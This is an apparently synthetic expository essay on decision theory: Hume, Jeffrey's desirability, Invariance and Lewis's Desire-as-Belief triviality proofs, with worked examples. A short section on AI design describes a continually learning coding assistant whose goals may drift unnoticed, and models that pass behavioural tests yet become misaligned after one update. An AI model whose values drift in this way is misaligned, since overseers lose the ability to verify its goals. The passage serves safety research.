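# Can an agent's values be insulated from its belief updates?

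## What would it mean to keep values separate from learning?

An agent's values are insulated from its belief updates if it can learn about the world without changing what it ultimately cares about. An agent is anything that chooses based on its beliefs and values, such as a person, a company, or perhaps a computer program. David Hume called reason the slave of the passions in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a chapter of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, and philosophers have argued ever since over whether beliefs alone can give anyone a reason to want something. In the twentieth century, decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, gave the argument an exact form. People who build AI systems now have a practical interest in it too.

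Values might be kept separate from learning even though people's desires change all the time as they learn. Someone who hears that a restaurant has poisoned its customers stops wanting to eat there, but hardly anyone would say that she has acquired new values, because she still wants a good dinner. Saying exactly what changed and what stayed the same requires a few tools from the theory of rational belief.

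### Beliefs, evidence and expected value

A proposition is a way things might be, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Decision theorists model a proposition as a set of possible worlds, where a world is a complete way for everything to be. The proposition that it will rain tomorrow is the set of all worlds in which it rains tomorrow. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident of some possibility has a credence of 0.8 in it. Rational credences obey the rules of probability, so if exactly one of a list of possibilities must hold, the credences in those possibilities add up to 1.

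A patient is deciding whether to take a drug that will either cure her or harm her. She values a cure at +10, harm at −10, and going without the drug at 0. Her credence in a cure is 0.8. The expected value of taking the drug is the average of the two outcomes' values, weighted by her credence in each outcome: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. This is greater than 0, so she wants the drug.

The patient also knows that some people carry a marker in their blood that makes harm much more likely. Her credence that she carries it is 0.2, split into 0.06 for "marker and cure" and 0.14 for "marker and harm". Then a blood test comes back positive. The standard rule for learning something with certainty is conditionalization, which says that the new credence in A after learning E equals the old credence in A given E, or P_E(A) = P(A and E) / P(E). The patient sets her credence in every possibility that conflicts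 with the evidence to zero, then scales up her other credences by a common factor until they add up to 1. Dividing 0.06 and 0.14 by 0.2 gives 0.3 for a cure and 0.7 for harm. The expected value of the drug is now 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4, so she refuses it.

Evidence often falls short of certainty. *Conditionalization*, an entry written for a companion to epistemology, mentions a cloth seen in dim light that could be green, blue or possibly even purple. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases in 1965. Under this rule, now known as Jeffrey conditionalization, experience shifts the agent's credences over some set of alternatives without making any of them certain, and her credences *given* each alternative stay the same. Suppose the patient's test strip had come out blurred and raised her credence in the marker only from 0.2 to 0.6. Her credence in a cure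 is still 0.3 given the marker and 0.74 / 0.8 = 0.925 given no marker. Her new credence in a cure is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.925 = 0.55, which gives the drug an expected value of 1, so she would take it, but only by a small margin.

| Possibility | Value | Credence before the test | After a clear positive | After a blurred strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, cure | +10 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Marker, harm | −10 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
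| No marker, cure | +10 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.37 |
| No marker, harm | −10 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Expected value of taking the drug | | 6 | −4 | 1 |

The patient's desire for the drug rises and falls with the evidence, while the column of values stays the same. Hume noticed this pattern when he wrote that he might long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but that the longing stops once somebody convinces him of his mistake. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes on decision theory, distinguishes derived desires, which rest partly on beliefs, from basic desires, which do not. The desire for the drug is derived from the desire to be well, which is basic, at least for this patient. Decision theorists represent basic desires by assigning numbers to outcomes specific enough to settle everything the agent cares about. In the limit, those outcomes are whole possible worlds,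 and their numbers are the agent's basic values.

### Four things "insulated" could mean

The most modest claim is that learning leaves ultimate values constant. The patient satisfies it, because the two values are +10 and −10 both before and after the test. This is always mathematically possible since, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, any assignment of basic values is compatible with any assignment of credences. Real agents may not behave like this, however. The example kept the two numbers fixed by stipulation, and the arithmetic does not rule out a frightening diagnosis changing what a person cares about.

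A bolder claim is that no belief rationally forces a desire. The patient turned against the drug when she learned about the marker, but only because she minds being harmed. Someone with the opposite values would go from −6 to +4 on the same evidence without breaking any rule of probability or expected value. The claim is harder to defend for beliefs about value itself than for beliefs about markers and cures. It is much less obvious that a rational person could believe that taking the drug would be *good* and remain indifferent to taking it.

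Insulation could also mean that an observer can tell which part of an agent's attitudes is belief and which part is value. Someone who watches the patient refuse the drug, and even learns that she rates it at −4, cannot yet tell why. Her credence in a cure may have dropped to 0.3, or it may still be 0.8 and she may have come to rate harm at −60 instead of −10, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−60) is also −4. Her other choices would narrow down the explanations, but it is unclear how far. Hájek and Pettit (2004) remark in a footnote to *Desire Beyond Belief* that, strictly speaking, an agent has no single value function, because several fit the same preferences equally well.

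Some agents' choices also affect what they will later want. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a person who must order her evening's drinks in advance. While sober, she prefers one drink to none or two, but after one she often wants another, so she must decide whether to order by her present preferences or her later ones. The drug case can be extended in a similar way by adding a second pill, which has no medical effect except that it makes people delighted to be ill, so that harm now counts as +10. The pill makes harm no less bad by the patient's present values, but by the values she would have after taking it, no outcome would be bad. If she rates her options by her future values, she has a motive to take the pill and stop worrying about the blood test. An agent is insulated in this last sense if it cannot steer its own future values, or at least has nothing to gain by doing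 so.

An agent can have one of these kinds of insulation and lack another. A servant might want whatever his employer has specified in a sealed letter. His values change when he reads it, so they are not constant under learning, but he could not influence what was written. If a person publishes an honest list of her values every morning, observers know what she values even if the list changes daily. Another person may keep the same values for life without ever giving anyone enough evidence to identify them. And if a person is rationally required to want whatever she believes is good, her values will stay constant as long as her beliefs about goodness do, even though those beliefs determine her desires throughout. An argument for or against one kind of insulation may therefore not apply to the others, so each needs its own test, beginning with the constancy of ultimate values.

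### Hume and his opponents

Hume separated belief from desire because he thought that only beliefs represent the world. A passion, his word for desires and emotions alike, represents nothing. He wrote that his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Only something that represents can conflict with the truth, so reasoning cannot show a passion to be false. It can show that the object of the passion does not exist, or that an action will not bring about what the person wants, and then the passion gives way. But Hume insisted that in those cases it was the judgment that was unreasonable.

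Philosophers usually sum this up by saying that belief and desire are "distinct existences". *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu, 2008) explains that this means the existence of one does not imply the existence of the other. Two people with the same beliefs may act very differently because they want different things. Sinhababu notes that Hume went further, holding that no belief or combination of beliefs is enough to produce a new desire by reasoning. On the Humean picture described in *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2008), a belief measures how much weight a proposition has in the agent's representation of the world, and a desire measures how strongly the agent prefers that proposition to be true.

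The rival view is that judging something good already involves wanting it. In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) gives his opponent an example. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates, Neiss and Meane. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. The opponent says that a belief about what is good has moved you against your desire.

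Lewis replied that some desires are warm and others are cold. You feel enthusiasm at the thought of having Neiss down the corridor, and none at the thought of hiring the best candidate, but you want the second thing too, and that cold desire won the vote. The reply does show that a Humean can describe the case. It is less clear that it explains where the cold desire came from, and an opponent will say that it came from the belief, or simply *is* the belief under another name. (Lewis had a stronger weapon in reserve, a proof that one precise version of the rival view conflicts with the standard rules for changing one's mind.)

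Much of the rival view's appeal comes from ordinary moral talk. Moral judgments look like beliefs, since people argue over whether they are true, yet someone who sincerely judges that she ought to help seems to have at least some motivation to do so. The philosopher Michael Smith set out three claims that appear inconsistent, which Sinhababu also discusses: that moral judgments express beliefs, that they motivate the people who make them, and that motivation always needs a desire distinct from any belief. A strict Humean accepts the third claim and so has to give up one of the first two.

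The rival view has everyday counterexamples if it is taken as a description of human psychology. People who are exhausted or depressed can believe that something would be good and feel no desire for it. The version worth testing concerns rational agents, and here the two camps disagree even about what a Humean must deny. Hájek and Pettit read Hume as denying that any belief *rationally requires* a desire, so anyone who asserts such a requirement disagrees with him. According to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), a Humean can accept that a rational person wants what she believes to be good, provided that the belief and the desire are separate states and that having one without the other is possible, even if irrational.

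If the more relaxed reading is right, Hume's separation of belief and desire does not by itself insulate an agent's values from its belief updates. Belief and desire could be distinct states, and reason could still require one to change whenever the other does. An agent that revised its beliefs about goodness would then have to revise its desires to match.

### Why designers of AI systems care

Most language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, do not learn from the people who use them. Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), test it and release it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Under continual learning, which many researchers are pursuing, the weights would keep changing while the model was in use. In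 January 2026 the Initiative judged that the most advanced models did not yet do this at scale, but it called the commercial pressure towards it immense.

A system meant to keep learning might change its goals without anybody noticing. The Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have honest reasons, such as testing their own company's security. The assistant picks up the pattern and gradually refuses less. It may have learned only a fact about its users, which would put it in the patient's position, with new credences and old values. Or it may have come to care less about preventing harm, in which case its goals have changed. Its refusals become rarer either way, so counting them won't show which has happened.

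Current methods are poorly suited to finding out. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk to researchers in the field, warned that many techniques for evaluating AI systems and for aligning them (giving them the goals their designers intend) assume a single model that stays the same. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* makes the same criticism of pre-release tests, and adds that developers calibrate their post-release monitors on the version they first shipped. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that language models can pass all the standard tests of outward behaviour and then become severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking update.

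The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists, as one remedy, building such systems in two parts, a stable one that holds the safe behaviour and a flexible one that learns. Current models have no such division, because the same weights carry the safety training and everything else. The proposal also depends on being able to separate a system's values from its beliefs well enough to store them in different parts.

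## What happens to an agent's desires when only its beliefs change?

Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) contains a theory of desire in which beliefs and values enter as separate ingredients, so it is possible to change one and calculate what happens. Jeffrey took the objects of desire to be propositions. A person can desire that it will rain, that a friend will recover, or that she herself will take a drug. The desirability of a proposition A, written V(A), is the average value of the worlds in which A is true, weighted by how likely each of them is if A is true:

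V(A) = Σ v(w) P(w given A)

Σ sums the products over all the worlds, assumed finite for simplicity, and v(w) is the basic value of world w. The patient's initial rating of 6 for the drug was a desirability in this sense.

According to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, the statistician Leonard Savage suggested to Jeffrey that V(A) measures "news value", meaning how much the agent would welcome the news that A is true. Bradley (2007) points out in *The kinematics of belief and desire* that this can differ from how good it would be to *make* A true.

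Bradley describes two ways in which new beliefs alter desires. The first is the patient's case, where she learned something about the probable effects of taking the drug, so taking it became less desirable. In the second, a friend sometimes serves lunch outdoors. You enjoy eating outside but have hay fever, so you hope he won't. Then you learn that the pollen count is low, and you start hoping he will. The pollen count doesn't affect where he serves lunch, but low pollen makes eating outside more pleasant. Jeffrey's formula covers both cases, and in both only the credences change.

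### Learning with fixed basic values

Suppose an agent learns B by conditionalization and her basic values stay as they were. Her new desirability for any proposition A is then

V_B(A) = Σ v(w) P_B(w given A) = Σ v(w) P(w given A and B) = V(A and B).

The middle step follows from conditionalization, because an agent who has learned B and then considers A averages over the worlds in which both are true. The patient's rating of −4 after the positive test therefore equals her earlier desirability for "I take the drug and I carry the marker", so she could have calculated it before the test.

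Putting A in place of B gives a special case:

V_A(A) = V(A and A) = V(A).

Philosophers call this Invariance, and Lewis used it as a premise in his proof against the rival to Hume's view. It holds because V(A) is an average over the worlds in which A is true, so learning that A is true does not change that average. Invariance applies only to the proposition that the agent has learned. The positive test lowered the desirability of taking the drug by 10 points but did not change the desirability of carrying the marker.

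### A second scale

Jeffrey also adopted a convention that is in tension with this result. The tautology, T, is true in every world, so V(T) is the average value of all worlds weighted by the agent's credences, or how good she expects things to be. Jeffrey set this number to 0, which is natural on the news-value reading because nobody learns anything from a tautology. Good news then has positive desirability and bad news has negative desirability. In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, Bradley (2006) notes that Jeffrey treated the zero as a scaling convention, but makes it an axiom himself, to match the axiom that T has probability 1.

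Setting T at 0 is harmless at any single moment, because one can always subtract the average from every value, but it causes a problem when the agent learns something. Once she is certain of A, she has ruled out every world in which A is false, so A and T have the same desirability. If T stays at 0, A must now be at 0 too. But by Invariance, A has the same desirability as before, so V(A) was 0 all along. The same is true of every proposition she could have learned, so no news could ever be good or bad.

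Stefánsson, in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014), concluded that Invariance is false and that it contradicts the theory in which Lewis used it. In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson gave this conclusion some support with an everyday example: if you are almost certain that you will survive the day, you won't be excited to hear that you will, but you would be devastated to hear that you won't. They also find a precedent in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they do not already have.

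In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz traces the problem instead to the assumption, in the derivation of Invariance, that basic values stay fixed. An agent cannot in general keep her basic values fixed and also keep T at 0. In his example, there are two worlds, w1 worth +1 and w2 worth −1. The agent gives them equal credence, so V(T) = 0. Then she learns that she is in w2. She can either keep the old numbers, which puts T at −1, or reset T to 0, which adds 1 to every value.

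| | Before learning | After, on the fixed scale | After, on the moving scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World w1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| World w2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tautology | 0 | −1 | 0 |

(Schwarz's post lists +1 for w2 on the fixed scale, but his formula gives −1.) World w1 is better than w2 by 2 points in every column, so after the bad news the agent still ranks the worlds as she did before. Jeffrey's formula gives no desirability to a proposition with zero credence, so the later figures for w1 are basic values only. The gap would be the same if her credence in w2 had risen only to 0.99. The fixed scale would then have put T at −0.98, and the moving scale would have put w1 at 1.98 and w2 at −0.02.

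The same correction works for Jeffrey conditionalization. Bradley calculates how much better or worse the world has turned out to be than the agent expected, and subtracts that amount from every desirability. Suppose the patient has already resolved to take the drug, so that her expectation for the world as a whole is 6. With T moved to 0, a cure is worth +4 to her and harm −16. A blurred test strip lowers her expectation from 6 to 1, which changes the two figures to +9 and −11. A clear positive changes them to +14 and −6. The gap between cure and harm is 20 throughout, and her values have not changed, though someone who saw only the figures for a cure might think she had come to care more and more about getting well.

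The moving scale also raised a puzzle, which Wolfgang Spohn and Ethan Bolker put to Jeffrey. Someone judges that an action would be good, decides to do it, and becomes certain that she will. The action now has the same desirability as the tautology, so she seems to have become indifferent to it, and one might wonder why she still does it. Suppose that acting is worth +1 to her and not acting −1, with equal credence at first. When her credence that she will act rises to 0.9, the moving scale puts acting at 0.2 and not acting at −1.8, so acting is still better by 2 points. When her credence reaches 1, there is no longer an open alternative to compare acting with. Jeffrey answered, in a passage Bradley quotes, that her indifference "is predicated on the very fact that you are enacting A".

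### How desirable is A if B is true?

The choice of scale underlies a longer dispute about conditional desirability, which is how desirable A is supposing B is true. Jeffrey and the decision theorist James Joyce, among others, use V(A and B). Bradley uses V(A and B) − V(B), setting V(T) to 0. Joyce calls the first measure absolute, because it gives the value of the whole situation, and the second relative, because it gives only the difference A makes given B.

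Bradley's best-known argument is about prices. In Schwarz's retelling, A and B are independent goods worth $5 each, so having both is worth $10. If you already have B, you should surely pay $5 for A, which is the relative measure. Bradley adds that anyone who priced things otherwise would be open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look fair to her but together leave her poorer. If she used the absolute measure as her price, a trader could sell her B for $5, sell her A for $10, and then buy both back for $10, making $5. Bradley admits that the argument is rough, since truths cannot easily be bought and sold and an extra dollar is not always worth the same.

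I don't think the money pump settles which measure is correct.

It shows what a sensible buyer pays. A buyer who thinks in absolute terms can find that price by subtracting the $5 value of what she already has from the $10 value of the whole situation. She loses money only if she mistakes the $10 total for the price of the last addition.

Bradley concedes that conditional preferences do not favour either measure. If you prefer white wine with fish to red wine with fish, you should prefer white to red on the supposition that your hosts are serving fish, and subtracting the value of fish from both sides doesn't change that ranking. He defends the relative measure on other grounds, one of which is that it gives a better account of independence. A natural definition is that A is independent of B if supposing B leaves the desirability of A unchanged. The two $5 goods pass this test on the relative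 measure but fail it on the absolute measure, because there supposing B raises the figure for A from $5 to $10. The absolute measure also makes every proposition independent of itself. This is a good reason to define independence with the relative measure, but someone who prefers the absolute measure for other purposes could adopt the same definition by saying that goods are independent when their values add up.

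Joyce objected that the relative measure makes it hard to see how people use suppositions to choose. In his example, someone is deciding between birding and surfing without knowing whether a friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Joyce would have her compare how good things are on the supposition that she goes birding with how good they are on the supposition that she goes surfing. On the relative measure both values are 0, because each supposition resets the zero point. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, replies that she can choose without this comparison. She can take the values she now gives to birding with binoculars and birding with a wetsuit, weight them by how likely each would be if she went birding, and do the same for surfing. He accepts that absolute measures are also of interest and that people can compare desirabilities across suppositions, but he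 rejects treating those comparisons as the foundation from which a theory derives its numbers.

Schwarz thinks arguing over which measure is correct is a mistake, like arguing over whether temperature is really in Celsius or in Fahrenheit. The relative measure seems right if desirability is what you would pay, but if it is how happy you would be to learn that A is true, the absolute measure seems right on the supposition of B. He credits the point to Jeffrey's *A note on the kinematics of preference* (1977), which answered Spohn and Bolker. Schwarz is clearly right about a single supposition, since the two measures then differ by a constant and rank everything alike. But the constant differs between suppositions, as the birding case shows, so anyone comparing desirabilities across suppositions has to say which scale she is using. Schwarz recommends keeping to one scale, and prefers the fixed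 one.

Invariance can also fail without any change of scale. Causal decision theorists rate an action by its choiceworthiness, which depends on what the action would bring about rather than on the news it would carry. Imagine a harmless drink worth +1 that is popular among people with a gene for a heart disease worth −10. A woman's credence that she will get the disease is 0.1, but it would rise to 0.5 if she learned she was going to have the drink. Since the drink does not cause the disease, its choiceworthiness is 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0. After she learns that she will have it, its choiceworthiness is 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4, which is also its news value, or desirability. Schwarz shows that, in general, learning A turns the choiceworthiness of A into its desirability. The woman's basic values and zero point did not change, so a failure of Invariance is not by itself evidence that someone's values have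 changed.

### What the rule assumes

Basic values survive learning in all these calculations because the update rule carries them over. Jeffrey's formula would work just as well if the agent replaced v with a new set of values every time she learned something. Bradley's version of the rule applies only when the experience doesn't change her conditional desires. For example, if someone prefers white wine with fish and red with meat, and phones her hosts to find out what is for dinner, she should adopt whichever preference fits the menu. But people also learn that there is a snake in the house by standing on it, or learn the effects of alcohol by drinking too much, and such experiences can change their attitudes in ways the information alone would not. Bradley sets these effects aside as non-rational. He also doubts that the arguments for keeping conditional preferences fixed are conclusive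 even when these effects are absent, and suggests that his theorem may only describe when the rule applies.

The rule as stated so far also requires fully specific worlds, because it assigns the basic values to them. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory, the version of Jeffrey's theory for which Bolker proved that credences and desirabilities can represent suitable preferences, has no such worlds, so v(w) cannot be defined in it. Its propositions are "atomless", which means that every proposition that could be true can be divided into more specific ones without end.

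In that theory, the desirability of each proposition in conjunction with the evidence still stays fixed. If the agent learns E, then on the fixed scale V_E(A and E) = V(A and E) for every A compatible with E. When the evidence only shifts her credences over several alternatives, the value of A in conjunction with each alternative stays the same. The patient with the blurred test strip can therefore revalue the drug without mentioning worlds. Taking it is worth −4 to her if she has the marker and 8.5 if she does not. The test raises her credence that she has the marker from 0.2 to 0.6, so the drug's average value falls from 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 8.5 = 6 to 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × 8.5 = 1.

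These fixed numbers still partly reflect the patient's beliefs, however. The −4 depends on her belief that a carrier who takes the drug has a 0.3 chance of a cure. If a new study raised that chance to 0.6, the −4 would become +2, and she would have to look to more specific conjunctions, such as "drug, marker and cure", to find a value that the study had not changed. If she cares only about a cure, she can stop there, because dividing that proposition further makes no difference to its value. But the Jeffrey-Bolker theory does not guarantee that an agent will ever reach a proposition whose value no longer depends on her beliefs.

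## Can desiring something be the same as believing it good?

Hume's opponents hold that judging something good involves wanting it. Lewis formalized this idea, named it Desire-as-Belief, and proved that rational agents can satisfy it only in trivial cases.

### The thesis and its appeal

According to Desire-as-Belief, a rational agent's desirability for any proposition A always equals her credence that A is good:

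V(A) = P(G(A))

If an agent is 60% confident that it would be good for the philosophy department to hire Meane, she desires that outcome to degree 0.6. Lewis wrote G(A), the proposition that A would be good, as an A with a small circle over it, pronounced "A-halo".

Desirabilities must therefore lie between 0 and 1, as credences do. Hájek and Pettit point out that any set of values with an upper and a lower limit can be rescaled to fit. Jeffrey's convention keeps the tautology's desirability at 0. Since nothing on this scale is worth less than 0, the convention can hold only if the agent values everything equally. The proofs therefore use the fixed scale, on which Invariance holds.

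Hájek and Pettit spell out an important part of the thesis that the equation leaves out. For each A, there is a single proposition G(A) for which the equation holds, whatever rational combination of credences and desirabilities the agent has. What it would take for hiring Meane to be good stays the same while the agent's opinions about it change. Without this condition the thesis would be nearly empty, since somebody who desires A to degree 0.6 will usually have credence 0.6 in some proposition. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, thinks Lewis meant to let G(A) differ between agents, whereas Hájek and Pettit take it to be the same for everyone. The proofs work on either reading, because they concern one agent who changes her mind and require only that her own G(A) stay the same throughout.

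Campbell distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the opposition to Hume. On the weak version, a rational agent's beliefs fix her desires. The strong version adds that rational agents who start with the same credences and receive the same evidence must want the same things. Lewis directed his proofs at the weak version.

The thesis is appealing partly because it is economical. Collins (1996) observes in *Supposition and Choice* that, if it were true, explanations of behaviour could mention beliefs about goodness instead of desires. It would also replace something subjective with an attitude towards something objective. Collins lists related ideas, including that degrees of belief are beliefs about objective chance, that hope is belief about objective hopefulness, and that terror is belief about objective ghastliness.

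The thesis also describes a harmony that one might expect of an ideal agent. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* credits this thought to the philosopher Graham Oddie, who suggested that such an agent would want whatever she believed to be morally good. If Lewis is right, no rational agent could do so in the exact way the thesis describes. This also matters to people who don't believe in objective goodness. They can read G(A) as "A would satisfy my considered desires", and it would be strange if a rational person could not want things to the degree that she believes they will satisfy her. Lewis's proofs count equally against the thesis on this reading, because they don't depend on what G(A) means.

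Collins also considers a cruder version, on which an agent desires A to degree x exactly when she is *certain* that A's goodness is x. This version fails for any agent who is unsure how good something is. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that hiring Meane has a goodness of 0.9 or 0.1. Averaging the two gives a desirability of 0.5, but on the crude version she can desire it to degree 0.5 only if she is certain that its goodness is exactly 0.5, and she is certain that it isn't. Desire-as-Belief avoids this problem by treating goodness as all or nothing and letting only the belief come in degrees.

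### Why learning breaks the equation

Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, which first appeared in 1996, gave the simpler of his two proofs. Take an agent who satisfies Desire-as-Belief and is uncertain both whether A is true and whether A is good. To begin with,

V(A) = P(G(A)).

Now suppose she learns A. Learning something does not make her irrational, so the thesis still applies to her, and by conditionalization her new credence in G(A) is her old credence in it given A:

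V_A(A) = P_A(G(A)) = P(G(A) given A).

By Invariance, which holds as long as her basic values stay fixed, V_A(A) = V(A). It follows that

P(G(A)) = P(G(A) given A).

This means that A and G(A) are probabilistically independent, so learning that A is true would not change her confidence that A is good. An agent's credences might happen to satisfy this condition. But the thesis applies to her at every stage of her life, so A and G(A) would have to remain independent whatever she learned, and ordinary evidence can make them dependent.

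Let A be the proposition that the department hires Meane, and suppose the agent starts with the credences in the table. A friend on the hiring committee, whom she trusts completely, tells her that if they turn Meane down, they will pass up a good appointment. The friend's statement is equivalent to "A or G(A)". It rules out only the last of the four possibilities, so she divides her other three credences by 0.8.

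| Possibility | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Department hires Meane, and hiring Meane is good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Department hires Meane, and hiring Meane is not good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Department turns Meane down, though hiring Meane would be good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Department turns Meane down, and hiring Meane would not be good | 0.2 | 0 |
| P(G(A)) | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| P(G(A) given A) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

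Before the remark, both figures at the bottom are 0.6, so her credences are independent and the thesis causes no trouble. After it, her credence that hiring Meane would be good is 0.75, so by Desire-as-Belief the desirability of hiring Meane is also 0.75. But that desirability must also equal her credence that hiring Meane would be good *given* that the department hires Meane, which is 0.375 / 0.625, still 0.6.

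The two figures diverge because they are averages over different worlds. The desirability of hiring Meane depends only on worlds in which the department hires Meane, and the friend's remark didn't rule out any of those worlds or change their relative probabilities. Her credence that hiring Meane would be good also depends on worlds in which the department turns Meane down.

Bradley and List use different evidence, "A and G(A) are not both true", which makes the result look even worse for the thesis. Suppose the friend had said that *if* they hire Meane, it won't be a good appointment. That rules out the first possibility instead of the last. The agent's credence in G(A) falls to 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, and her credence in G(A) given A falls to 0. She is now sure that if they hire Meane, it won't be good. Desire-as-Belief still requires her to want the appointment to degree 0.43, only because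 it might have been good in the cases where it doesn't happen.

Hájek and Pettit argue that the thesis would fail even if it required desirability and credence in goodness only to be nearly equal, or proportional, because the two can diverge widely in either direction. If the agent's credence that the department will hire Meane were 0.01, and her credence in G(A) given A were 0.6, her overall credence in G(A) could be anything from 0.006 to 0.996. They describe anyone who keeps the thesis as "epistemically paralysed", because she cannot change her mind by the standard rules without violating the thesis. Lewis thought it more reasonable to give up the thesis than the rules.

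### Agents who escape

The proof does not apply to an agent who, for every proposition, is certain either whether it is true or whether it is good. Arló Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) describe such an agent in their title, *Desire-as-belief implies opinionation or indifference*. An opinionated agent has no relevant uncertainty, and an indifferent one doesn't care how things turn out. Their proof, which also relies on Invariance, was much simpler than Lewis's original, and Lewis simplified it further in 1996.

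An example with three possibilities open to the agent shows why she must be indifferent to satisfy the thesis. Each possibility must be worth exactly 0 or 1 to her, because any value in between would mean she is uncertain whether it is good, and the proof would then apply to it. Suppose she values the first at 1 and the second at 0. The proposition that either the first or the second is true then has a value between 0 and 1, so by the thesis she is uncertain whether it is good. She is also uncertain whether it is true, since the third possibility is open. The proof therefore applies to this proposition, and she cannot satisfy the thesis. She can satisfy it only if all three possibilities are worth the same to her.

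### Lewis's first proof, and a version without numbers

In his original proof of 1988, Lewis used Jeffrey conditionalization, so the agent need not become certain of anything. Suppose that experience changes her credence in some proposition E to x. As Hájek and Pettit outline the argument, her credence in G(A) then changes along a straight line,

P(G(A)) = x P(G(A) given E) + (1 − x) P(G(A) given not-E),

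while the desirability of A changes as one such expression divided by another:

V(A) = [x P(A given E) V(A and E) + (1 − x) P(A given not-E) V(A and not-E)] / [x P(A given E) + (1 − x) P(A given not-E)].

Everything on the right except x stays fixed. The two sides may be equal for some values of x, but a change in credence will usually make them unequal.

For example, let E be the proposition that Meane's references are honest. The committee is careful, so the agent's credence that it will hire Meane is 0.9 if the references are honest and 0.1 if they are not. Her credence that hiring Meane would be good is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, and the desirability of hiring Meane is also 0.8 and 0.2. The thesis therefore holds when she is certain either way about the references, but fails for the credences in between.

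| Credence that the references are honest | Credence that hiring Meane would be good | Desirability of hiring Meane |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The desirability exceeds the credence because the news that the department had hired Meane would be evidence that the references were honest. An agent whose credence in their honesty was 0.5 would raise it to 0.9 on hearing the news. Jeffrey's formula accounts for this, but her present credence in G(A) does not. The two columns would agree throughout if honest references made no difference to Meane's chances. Lewis later called this proof "needlessly complicated", but it shows that the conflict arises from partial changes of mind as well as from learning something for certain.

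Collins (1988), in *Belief, Desire, and Revision*, proved a result similar to Lewis's for a qualitative version of the thesis, in which beliefs have no numerical degrees. This version also conflicts with plausible constraints on how a rational agent revises her beliefs.

### Weaker principles fail too

In *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, Russell and Hawthorne (2015) take the argument much further. They first derive a more vivid absurdity from Desire-as-Belief, which they call the Pessimistic Conclusion: whatever is not good must be the case.

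Suppose the agent learns "A or B", where B can be any proposition. This rules out no world in which A is true, so the desirability of A stays the same, and by Desire-as-Belief so does her credence in G(A). If B is G(A), then learning "A or G(A)" must leave her credence in G(A) unchanged. But "A or G(A)" follows from G(A), and learning something that follows from a hypothesis makes the hypothesis more probable, unless the agent had already ruled the hypothesis out or was already certain of what she learned. So if she gives G(A) any credence, she must already have been certain of "A or G(A)". For example, someone who has not ruled out an earthquake tomorrow and has a credence of 0.01 that an earthquake would be good must be certain that either there will be an earthquake or an earthquake would be good. Her credence that there will be one must therefore be at least 0.99.

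An opponent of Hume might blame Lewis's formulation for these results. Russell and Hawthorne agree that the formulation is odd. It puts credences and values on a single scale, although values have no obvious zero or unit, and it conflates how *likely* something is to be good with how good it might be. A mystery box might be almost certain to contain something mildly good, such as a pair of socks, but have a small chance of containing a deadly python. You could be confident that getting the box would be good and still rationally not want it.

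They therefore test principles that avoid these oddities. Under Comparative Value, an agent who learns that A is better than B must then give A a higher desirability than B, unless she has ruled one of them out. Under Good News, an agent who learns that A is good must then give A a higher desirability than the tautology. Both principles fail, although they sound almost undeniable. They fail because, under conditionalization, the order in which an agent learns things makes no difference, and learning something twice has the same effect as learning it once.

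Suppose a woman learns that she will receive a million dollars, then that she will have a pleasant lunch, and then that the money is better than the lunch. By Comparative Value, the money is now more desirable to her than the lunch. But the desirability of the money is how good she would expect things to be if she learned that she was getting it, and she has already learned that. Since the order in which she learns things doesn't matter, and neither does learning them twice, learning it again would leave her expectations unchanged. The money is therefore exactly as desirable as a tautology. The same is true of the lunch, so the two are equally desirable. Comparative Value can hold only if no rational agent ever leaves open the possibility that she will get both the money and the lunch and that the money is better. But all of this can obviously be true together.

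The argument against Good News is the same, except that the tautology replaces the lunch, and it leads to the conclusion that nothing good is ever true. Russell and Hawthorne also consider a principle on which an agent who learns that A has value x must give A a desirability of x. That principle would mean that if one box contains ten dollars and another contains twenty, you cannot receive both.

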